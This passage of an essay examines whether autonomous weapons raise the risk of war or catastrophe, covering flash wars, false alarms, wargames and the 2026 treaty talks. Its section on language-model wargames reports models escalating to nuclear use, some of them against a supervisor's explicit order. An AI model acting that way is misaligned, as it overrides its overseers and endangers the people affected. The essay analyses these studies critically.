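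The civilian share of war deaths is uncertain too. In the recent wars kbog looked at, it ranged from 0.3% in the Falklands to about 80% in Kosovo. These figures mostly leave out people who died later from disease or hunger. In the 1991 Gulf War, civilians made up at most 17% of direct deaths, but if 300,000 more died from the war's effects on public health, the civilian share would be about 70%. kbog accepts that indirect deaths matter, but replies that alternatives to war, such as economic sanctions, also cause them.

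Another assumption is that each war would kill as many civilians as before. Accurate machines might kill fewer, but an army that can't hurt its enemy by killing soldiers may instead attack the factories, power stations and cities behind the machines.

The assumption in kbog's calculation that matters most for extinction risk is that the extra wars would be about as deadly as existing ones. Suppose that wars kill 100,000 people a year and automation would save 50,000 of them. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, automation would have to raise its yearly probability by only 0.05 percentage points to cancel out the lives saved. Nobody can measure such a small change, so the calculation is weak evidence about whether automation would make the world safer overall.

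### Flash wars

A second worry is that machines could start fighting without anyone deciding to start a war. In a similar case in 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for the same biology book. One program charged slightly less than the other, which in turn charged about 1.27 times the first one's price. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost more than $23 million, even though both programs were working as their owners intended.

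Something similar but much faster happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. A large automated sale helped set off a "flash crash", in which trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index fell hundreds of points within minutes. An exchange's software then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Prices began to recover, and the market regained most of its losses that afternoon.

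In a flash war, two automated systems would react to each other faster than people can intervene. For example, two navies might have armed, uncrewed boats patrolling the same strait. One boat turns sharply to avoid a fishing vessel. The other side's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack and jams the boat's radio. The first boat is programmed to treat jamming as hostile, so it fires, and nearby boats on both sides join in. The admirals on each side learn of the fight a minute later, after both have lost several boats, and each has records suggesting that the other side started it.

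A stock exchange can pause trading for everyone, but no equivalent body can pause the weapons on both sides of a conflict. Each navy would be afraid to switch off its boats first. But boats and missiles take time to travel, and boats run out of ammunition, so a flash war would probably stay limited to the weapons already in range until people decided to send more.

kbog argues that most such clashes wouldn't lead to war, just as most flash crashes don't lead to recessions, and that a country can accept money for lost machines more easily than for dead soldiers. This is convincing if the machines destroy only each other. It is much less convincing if they sink a ship with 300 people on board.

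The problem would also be hard to test for in advance. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, points out that countries keep their military AI secret. Opposing systems will therefore probably interact for the first time in a real crisis.

The closest real case so far involved drones under human control. In May 2025, India and Pakistan sent hundreds of drones across their border in the first large drone battle between nuclear-armed countries. Within days they were also firing missiles at each other's air bases. Drones let both governments strike without risking pilots, which may have made it easier to keep fighting. But the fighting took days to escalate, and they agreed to a ceasefire on the fourth day.

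### Accidents and false alarms

Automated defenses have already fired on friendly aircraft. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at it. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. That approach might have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

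These mistakes couldn't start a war, because the victims were allies. An accident involving a rival would be more dangerous, but even deliberate attacks have not always led to war. When Turkey shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border in November 2015, Russia responded mainly with economic sanctions.

False alarms about nuclear attacks leave much less room for error. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and reported a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar hadn't confirmed any. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

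The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war may be exaggerated, because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to respond. His case does show that a person can notice when a warning makes no sense. A programmer could have written Petrov's two reasons into the software, but only by thinking of them beforehand.

A rule to ignore small attacks would also have failed in November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the computers of the North American air defense command and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. An automated system that waited for the same confirmation might have done equally well, but waiting uses up the time that automation is supposed to save.

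### Wargames with human players

Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). People played the governments of the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in a near future where autonomous weapons were widespread. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve.

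Wong and colleagues also concluded that uncrewed forces may be worse at deterring an attack. An enemy that attacks a base full of soldiers knows it will probably have to fight their country, but it might expect to get away with destroying some robots. This was a single game, so it can show how escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

Human players can also be much more reckless than real governments. No real crisis has ended in a nuclear exchange, but according to the political scientist Paul Bracken, a 1983 wargame called Proud Prophet, in which senior American officials took part, ended in one that killed half a billion people.

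### Wargames played by language models

Since 2024, researchers have also had language models play the leaders. In the best-known early study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five models that are now several generations old ran invented countries that could negotiate, trade, arm themselves or attack. All five tended to escalate at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare.

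A 2025 study tested twelve newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, and got similar results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that some of the models launched nuclear strikes even when a supervisor had ordered them not to, and better reasoning ability didn't solve the problem.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield.

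All-out nuclear war occurred only three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. The other two occurred because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, to represent accidents and unauthorized actions. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a drastic nuclear option short of all-out war. Claude never reached all-out war, although it used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games.

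GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not be the only cause of the increase. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

Singer summarizes the main result as the models having "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The 95% is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike, though it sounds like the share of decisions. An average game had about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a strike, nearly half the games would include at least one. A chance of about 9% per decision is enough to reach 95% of games, which is still alarming, but much less so than the headline.

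Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured individual decisions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation in a crisis, and varied details such as which country the model was advising. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models recommended threatening to use them 8% to 22% of the time.

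The answers were also unstable. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions. For 24% of the questions, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Models also recommended a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

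These simulations are weak evidence about what governments would do, mainly because no government is known to let a language model make such decisions. The games also push players toward escalation. Payne's models played for territory, and some of their instructions said that an opportunity might not come again. A real leader has reason to give up a province rather than start a nuclear war that may leave no country to govern. The models can't die in a nuclear war, and they were trained partly on Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable.

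It is also hard to say whether the models are more aggressive than people, because Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. They describe an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive, but its scenario had no nuclear options.

The results are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. An officer who asks a model for advice will usually ask once, and won't know that asking again might have produced a different answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, the least consistent model in the escalation scenarios, gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations on 42% of the questions.

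### Six ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war

An AI system can make nuclear war more likely without controlling a nuclear weapon. Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could contribute to this risk.

| Where AI comes in | How it could contribute to nuclear war |
|---|---|
| Nuclear command | AI authorizes launches or selects targets, so an error could lead directly to an attack |
| The speed of conflict | Leaders have less time to think, or believe that they do |
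| Supporting systems, such as power grids and intelligence databases | A failure there disrupts or misleads the people in charge of nuclear forces |
| Information | Fake videos and reports mislead leaders, and a third country could use them to provoke two rivals |
| Cyberattacks | An attack on military computers looks like preparation for a nuclear strike |
| The balance between nuclear powers | Drones track submarines or wait near missile bases, so one side fears that it could lose its weapons |

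Only the last of these depends much on the drones and robots that people usually call killer robots. The others involve computers used to advise, analyze, deceive or break into networks. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would therefore leave most of this danger in place.

The drones in the last row could start a war without attacking anything. If a government thinks an enemy is about to destroy its nuclear weapons, it has a reason to use them first, even if the enemy is only watching them.

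Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields was a partial test of this fear. Its drones destroyed or damaged bombers from Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia's published doctrine allowed a nuclear response to attacks that would undermine its ability to retaliate. Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. It still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so the attack didn't threaten its ability to retaliate, but one that did might provoke a nuclear response.

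A nuclear war could easily pass the threshold for a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people. Smoke from burning cities could also block sunlight and ruin harvests. By one estimate, a war with 100 nuclear bombs could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, although scientists disagree about how severe these effects would be.

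Extinction is less certain. Some researchers expect that humanity would survive even if more than 90% of people died. Others answer that the survivors might never rebuild, or might build a much worse society. Either outcome could count as an existential catastrophe, so a failed recovery of this kind is the most plausible way for a war that began with drones to threaten humanity's future.

### Would leaders hand over nuclear decisions?

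Singer argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI systems are still too easy to fool with false data, and nobody has data from a nuclear war to train them on. A US law passed in 2024 calls for keeping a person involved in nuclear decisions, and President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed the same year that AI should never have the authority to launch.

His main reason is political. Launching nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and politicians rarely doubt their own judgment. Dictators are even less willing to share power. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which were for AI to make nuclear decisions. Armies also have little need for such a system, since most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

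Official statements are mostly consistent with his view. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control. These promises are hard to check, but Maas and colleagues also found that few states seemed interested in fully automating nuclear command.

The argument is weaker for AI advice. Singer doubts that a leader would follow an AI against their own judgment. One reader replied that a president with access to the best military adviser in history would surely consult it, at least as one adviser among many. The reader is probably right. A leader could remain formally in charge even if AI had written the intelligence report, listed the options and estimated what the enemy would do next.

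Singer thinks that AI is making nuclear war more likely through its effects on people. One example is an arms race in which every country feels less safe the more it spends. Another is a mistake like the one many European leaders made before the First World War, when they wrongly believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favored the attacker. That belief encouraged them to move quickly. Singer sees a similar belief today that AI rewards whoever strikes first.

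The argument from countermeasures has a serious problem. Even if defenses are as strong as the weapons, leaders who believe the defenses are weaker may still attack, and they would discover their mistake only after the war had started.

Singer also worries about hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to maneuver around defenses. He says they could cut the time for deciding on a response from 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10. Countries with early-warning satellites may lose less time, because they can still detect the rocket that launches the weapon. These weapons usually fly toward a target that people chose, so they aren't autonomous weapons in the sense used here.

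### Can fast replies prevent a surprise attack?

Speed could also make war less likely. A surprise attack works best when the defender can't respond in time. On the first morning of the Six-Day War in 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. kbog argues that countries will hesitate to launch such attacks if the enemy's machines can respond immediately.

The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once officials had switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles almost automatically if it detected signs of a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin. A few people remained part of the process, according to Maas and colleagues. The system might have made Soviet leaders more patient, because leaders who know their country can retaliate after their deaths don't have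 to launch at the first warning.

But a threat can deter only enemies who know about it, and the Soviet Union kept Dead Hand secret. Discussing survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, Payne notes that an automatic threat may be more believable because people can't easily call it off. Being hard to call off also makes it dangerous when the warning is false.

The case for speed is much stronger for defense than for retaliation. A ship's automatic gun that mistakes a flock of birds for an attack usually wastes only some ammunition, but a system that responds to the same mistake by automatically bombing the supposed attacker's airfield could start a war.

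## The case for restrictions and the record of treaties

Most reasons for restricting autonomous weapons would hold even if the weapons could never threaten humanity's survival. These reasons concern harm to civilians, accountability, dignity and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. Earlier treaties suggest that a narrow ban could work, at least for weapons that armies can do without. But the CCW's members haven't agreed on any ban. In November 2026, they gave themselves two more years and left open whether the result will be legally binding.

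### Reasons that don't depend on extinction

The laws of war require attackers to tell soldiers from civilians and to spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which machines could attack people without a significant risk of breaking these rules. This reason for restrictions depends partly on what machines can do, so it will be much weaker if, as Arkin hopes, they eventually behave better than soldiers.

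Accountability could remain a problem even then. When a machine kills a civilian by mistake, the commander may not have intended the death and the programmer may not have foreseen it, so a court may have nobody to convict. But ordinary weapons also malfunction, and a state can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty, so the gap is mostly in criminal punishment.

The argument from dignity applies even to a machine that never hits the wrong person. In 2023, Egypt's representative told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. On this view, using such a machine would be wrong because nobody would have considered the victim's life before ending it. A skeptic can answer that the victims of an artillery barrage get no such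 consideration either.

The ICRC also expects armed groups and criminals to acquire or modify weapons that target people, as they have done with other weapons. It warns that police might use them too, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. A treaty could keep states from mass-producing and exporting much more capable weapons than a converted hobby drone, though it couldn't stop anyone from converting one.

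### Reasons that partly depend on it

Campaigners sometimes mention larger dangers. Shortly before the November conference, a Human Rights Watch official spoke of "existential dangers" in the organization's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). But the specific risks the statement lists are unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and weaker accountability. These could all justify a treaty, but none comes close to causing extinction.

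The risk of escalation is a different argument for restrictions. In the resolution it approved in 2023, the committee expressed concern about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict. Preventing a small war or a flash war between two navies is worthwhile in itself, but the argument becomes far more important if such a war could turn nuclear, so its weight depends partly on how likely that is.

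Some people who worry about advanced AI also want a treaty as practice for governing it. Governments would learn to define a fast-changing technology, consult experts and agree on limits with their rivals. This reason does depend on an existential threat, though one from AI in general more than from drones. Stop Killer Robots counts 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons so far, and if they end without a treaty, governments may instead conclude that agreements about AI are hopeless. Rules about when a drone may fire also have little in common with rules about training a powerful AI model.

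### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC doesn't want to ban all autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* sets out a proposal with two parts:

1. States would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and weapons that target people directly.
2. They would restrict all other autonomous weapons by limiting the kinds of targets, the area, the duration, the situations and the scale of use.

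The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. Its example of an excluded target is a bus that soldiers use temporarily. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but unlike a tank, it can go back to carrying civilians, and a machine might strike it then.

Under this proposal, machines could not target people, but they could still kill the people inside the tanks and warships they attack. The table below shows how the proposal and a total ban on autonomous weapons would each apply to several kinds of weapon.

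| Weapon | Red Cross proposal | Total ban |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles | Allowed within limits | Banned |
| Interceptor that finds and hits attack drones by itself | Allowed within limits | Banned |
| Drone that searches for tanks | Allowed within limits | Banned |
| Drone that attacks any vehicle on a road | Banned | Banned |
| Drone that searches for people by their faces | Banned | Banned |
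| Drone whose pilot chooses every target | Not covered | Not covered |

The proposal would outlaw the weapon in *Slaughterbots*, and its limit on scale could apply to very large attacks on permitted targets. The proposal would do less to prevent nuclear escalation, because submarines and missile launchers are military by nature, and a machine that targeted them could be legal.

### Objections to a treaty

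Marks is partly right that treaties only bind honorable countries, since a government planning a massacre would ignore a ban. But the ICRC's proposal would weaken a law-abiding army much less than a total ban would, because the army could keep autonomous weapons that attack missiles, vehicles and other drones. It could still use piloted drones against soldiers.

This disadvantage would grow if jamming made piloted drones useless. An army that obeyed the rule might then face enemy drones that hunted soldiers on their own, and it couldn't use such drones itself. It could still use artillery, drones controlled by cable and machines that attack the enemy's launchers, but some governments would find the disadvantage unacceptable.

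Singapore raised a related problem in a September 2026 debate, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate shared the goal of binding rules but said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use the weapons didn't join. Such a treaty could still influence those states' suppliers and allies, though it wouldn't bind the states with the largest arsenals.

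Inspection may be an even harder problem. Two drones that look identical can run different software, and an army could install the forbidden version on the first day of a war. During the talks, the chair recorded that the experts' definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", regardless of its purpose or primary function. A state therefore couldn't exempt a weapon by promising to use it only under supervision, but an inspector would still have to find out what the weapon can do. Türkiye stated at the same meeting that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data, according to a second UN transcript.

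However, the laws of war mostly work without inspectors. The ban on shooting prisoners, for example, relies on investigators who gather evidence after the crime. They could do the same with autonomous weapons if the machines kept reliable records of each attack. A country probably could not be sure that its rival had no banned software. The difficulty of inspection is therefore a strong objection to relying on a treaty for early warning, but a weaker one to having rules at all.

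Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons, and its delegate at the September debate saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions. That law does forbid attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. The ICRC replies that it leaves some questions open, and wants specific rules to supplement it.

The dispute over the experts' text supports the ICRC here. Brazil complained that the final version didn't clearly recognize existing duties, particularly the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Türkiye joined the consensus only on the understanding that some passages didn't describe law binding on every state. If governments disagree about what the present law requires, it is hard to say that it is already clear enough.

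Another objection, based on the argument from countermeasures, is that defenders may need autonomous weapons themselves because people can't react fast enough to a mass attack. This is convincing against a total ban but not against the ICRC's proposal, which allows machines to shoot down missiles and drones. CCW GGE LAWS (2025), an earlier draft by the expert group from December 2025, went further and would have let states keep small numbers of otherwise unlawful weapons for training and for developing countermeasures.

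The proposal would still make it illegal for an army to defend a border with automatic guns against soldiers crossing on foot, because the guns would be targeting people. For a small country next to a much larger one, that may be the hardest part to accept.

### Blinding lasers

The ICRC cites the ban on blinding lasers as evidence that early action works. CCW members adopted a protocol against these weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them widely. China was trying to sell a portable laser that could damage people's eyes, and the United States canceled a rifle-mounted laser that autumn. Both countries later joined the protocol, as did Russia and Israel, and no army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular weapon since.

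Acting early probably helped, because no army yet depended on the weapon. But the protocol also didn't require armies to give up much. Soldiers with rifles have little need to blind their enemies, and the protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors.

The protocol also doesn't prevent Ukraine or Israel from shooting down drones with lasers. This makes it quite a good precedent for the ICRC's proposal, which likewise separates attacks on people from attacks on objects. The protocol is weaker evidence that armies would give up a weapon they valued highly, because drones that find soldiers by themselves would be far more useful in war than blinding lasers.

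### Chemical weapons

Armies gave up poison gas only after using it on a huge scale in the First World War. A 1925 protocol prohibited its use, and in the Second World War the armies fighting in Europe had large stocks but almost never used them on the battlefield. They feared retaliation, and gas masks made the weapon less effective against prepared troops. This countermeasure made the ban easier to obey. If cheap interceptors made autonomous drones less useful, armies might find it easier to give up some of them too.

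This restraint didn't protect people who had no masks and no way to retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used chemical weapons in China. Germany didn't use its nerve gas in battle, but it murdered millions of people with poison gas in its camps. A rule that holds between two strong armies may therefore do nothing to protect a population from its own government.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added inspections and required members to destroy their stocks. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. This was a success, although it came more than a decade late. The UN's *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* notes that Libya, Russia and the United States had missed an extended deadline in 2012.

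Some governments still cheated. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 of its production facilities, but in September 2024 they still couldn't consider its declaration accurate and complete. That December, the General Assembly condemned the use of chemical weapons since 2012 in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Britain, and the poisoning of Alexei Navalny in Russia.

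These violations show that a treaty can fail to protect people and still have value. Most states obeyed this one and destroyed weapons that could have killed far more people than the violators did. However, inspectors could visit chemical plants and measure stockpiles, but they would have no equally reliable way to check the software in millions of drones.

### Landmines

The landmine treaty is the closest precedent in how it defines the weapons it bans. It covers mines that explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and the ICRC uses almost the same words for the autonomous weapons it wants to prohibit.

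Supporters of a mine ban couldn't get one under the CCW, so they negotiated a treaty outside it in 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty still changed a great deal. Its members destroyed tens of millions of mines, legal trade almost stopped, and recorded casualties fell by more than half over about the next fifteen years. Even countries that didn't join came under pressure to use fewer mines.

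The Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines held best in countries that didn't expect an invasion. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. A Reuters report published by ThePrint in March 2026 mentions these withdrawals as part of the difficult background to the talks on autonomous weapons. Ukraine also announced it was suspending the treaty, although a country at war can't complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends.

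Marks could fairly use the withdrawals as evidence for his view, since governments left when obeying the treaty seemed to put them at a disadvantage against a neighbor that hadn't joined. But over more than two decades, the treaty had already prevented many deaths and injuries. It failed where people expected mines to help stop an invading army, and autonomous weapons may have similar appeal along the same borders.

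### What the experts agreed in September 2026

A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on a set of possible elements for an agreement on autonomous weapons. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements include a working definition and confirm that the laws of war apply. They also require control and human judgment, describe measures to reduce risks, and keep responsibility for the weapons with people.

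The text isn't binding, and the last week of talks weakened it. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version doesn't mention ethics or the design and development of the weapons, and it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Traceability may be the most serious loss, because investigators would need records to find out who was responsible for an unlawful attack.

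The report also lacks both of the prohibitions the ICRC proposed, but the ICRC still called it a sufficient basis for negotiations. At the September debate, the ICRC's delegate said that the experts had completed their task, then added twelve synonyms for "completed" to discourage anyone from giving them the same task again.

### Where the main countries stand

Russia wants the talks to stay in the CCW and the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. It accepts that people should control the weapons but would let each state decide how. Its delegate also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, which is similar to Arkin's argument. The claim is less persuasive coming from Russia, whose drone pilots have hunted civilians in Kherson.

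The United States also wants the work to stay in the CCW. In September, it asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings and smaller groups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply existing law. These may be sensible ways to resolve hard questions, but they would delay any binding rules. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that the United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to a treaty.

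The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it doesn't ban weapons that target people. President Trump ordered an update due in September 2026, so the rules may have changed.

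In a brief statement in September, Israel welcomed the report, stressed that the report didn't determine the legal form of any agreement, and offered to continue the discussion. China said it supported the continued development of rules and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept, which left its view of a binding treaty unclear. In 2018, China described the weapons it would ban as machines that nobody could stop once they had started, a definition that few real weapons would meet.

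Ukraine has more experience with drones than almost any other country, but it didn't speak in the September debate. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported that The Guardian had listed Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol. A protocol like the one the ICRC proposed would be compatible with Ukraine's defense needs, since Ukraine could keep developing automatic interceptors.

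India doesn't want new rules to impede research or stigmatize the technology, and would continue the discussions. Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, openly opposes a binding treaty.

Brazil wants a legally binding protocol and called another round of discussion unacceptable. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand also want negotiations, as do Norway and Switzerland, which would accept a mixture of binding rules and voluntary guidelines. This combination might be easier for the major powers to join, though they could sign the guidelines and ignore the binding rules.

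### What the votes show

Support for action looks overwhelming in the UN General Assembly. Its disarmament committee approved the 2023 resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, the United States voted for it, and China and Israel abstained. In 2025, 156 states supported a resolution that asked the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

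In October 2026, the committee approved another resolution, this time calling for the negotiation of an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to A News, the ICRC says that 163 states supported it, or about 84% of the UN's members. But Assembly resolutions like these aren't binding, and some governments that vote for them don't push for a treaty in Geneva. In September, Human Rights Watch counted only 70 of the CCW's 128 members, or about 55%, in favor of moving to negotiations.

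American policy has also changed since 2023. In December 2025, the United States, Russia and Israel voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI that mainly arranged informal discussions. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports a vote of 167 to 5.

On the same day, the Assembly demanded human control over the computers that command nuclear weapons, but by only 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against it. These nuclear powers may have objected to other parts of the resolution, which also referred to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. Still, the proposal that came closest to addressing the most plausible route to an existential catastrophe received much less support than the resolutions on autonomous weapons.

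### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and supporters of a treaty hoped to begin negotiations at the seventh, which opened on 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favor of a treaty.

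Every member had to agree at the UN talks. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Members reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations wouldn't accept "negotiate".

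The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, a political declaration or something else. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Both reactions are reasonable. The experts previously had to list elements and now have to develop an instrument, which is progress. But any member can still block the result in 2028, and the three countries that opposed binding rules have not promised to accept them later.

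Supporters could also leave the CCW, as they did for landmines. A News reports that Stop Killer Robots had already identified the General Assembly as a place to negotiate if consensus failed. No single state could veto a treaty there, and the text could include the ICRC's ban on weapons that target people. But South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums, and the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay out. Supporters may therefore have to choose between a strong treaty without the main military powers and a weak agreement with them.
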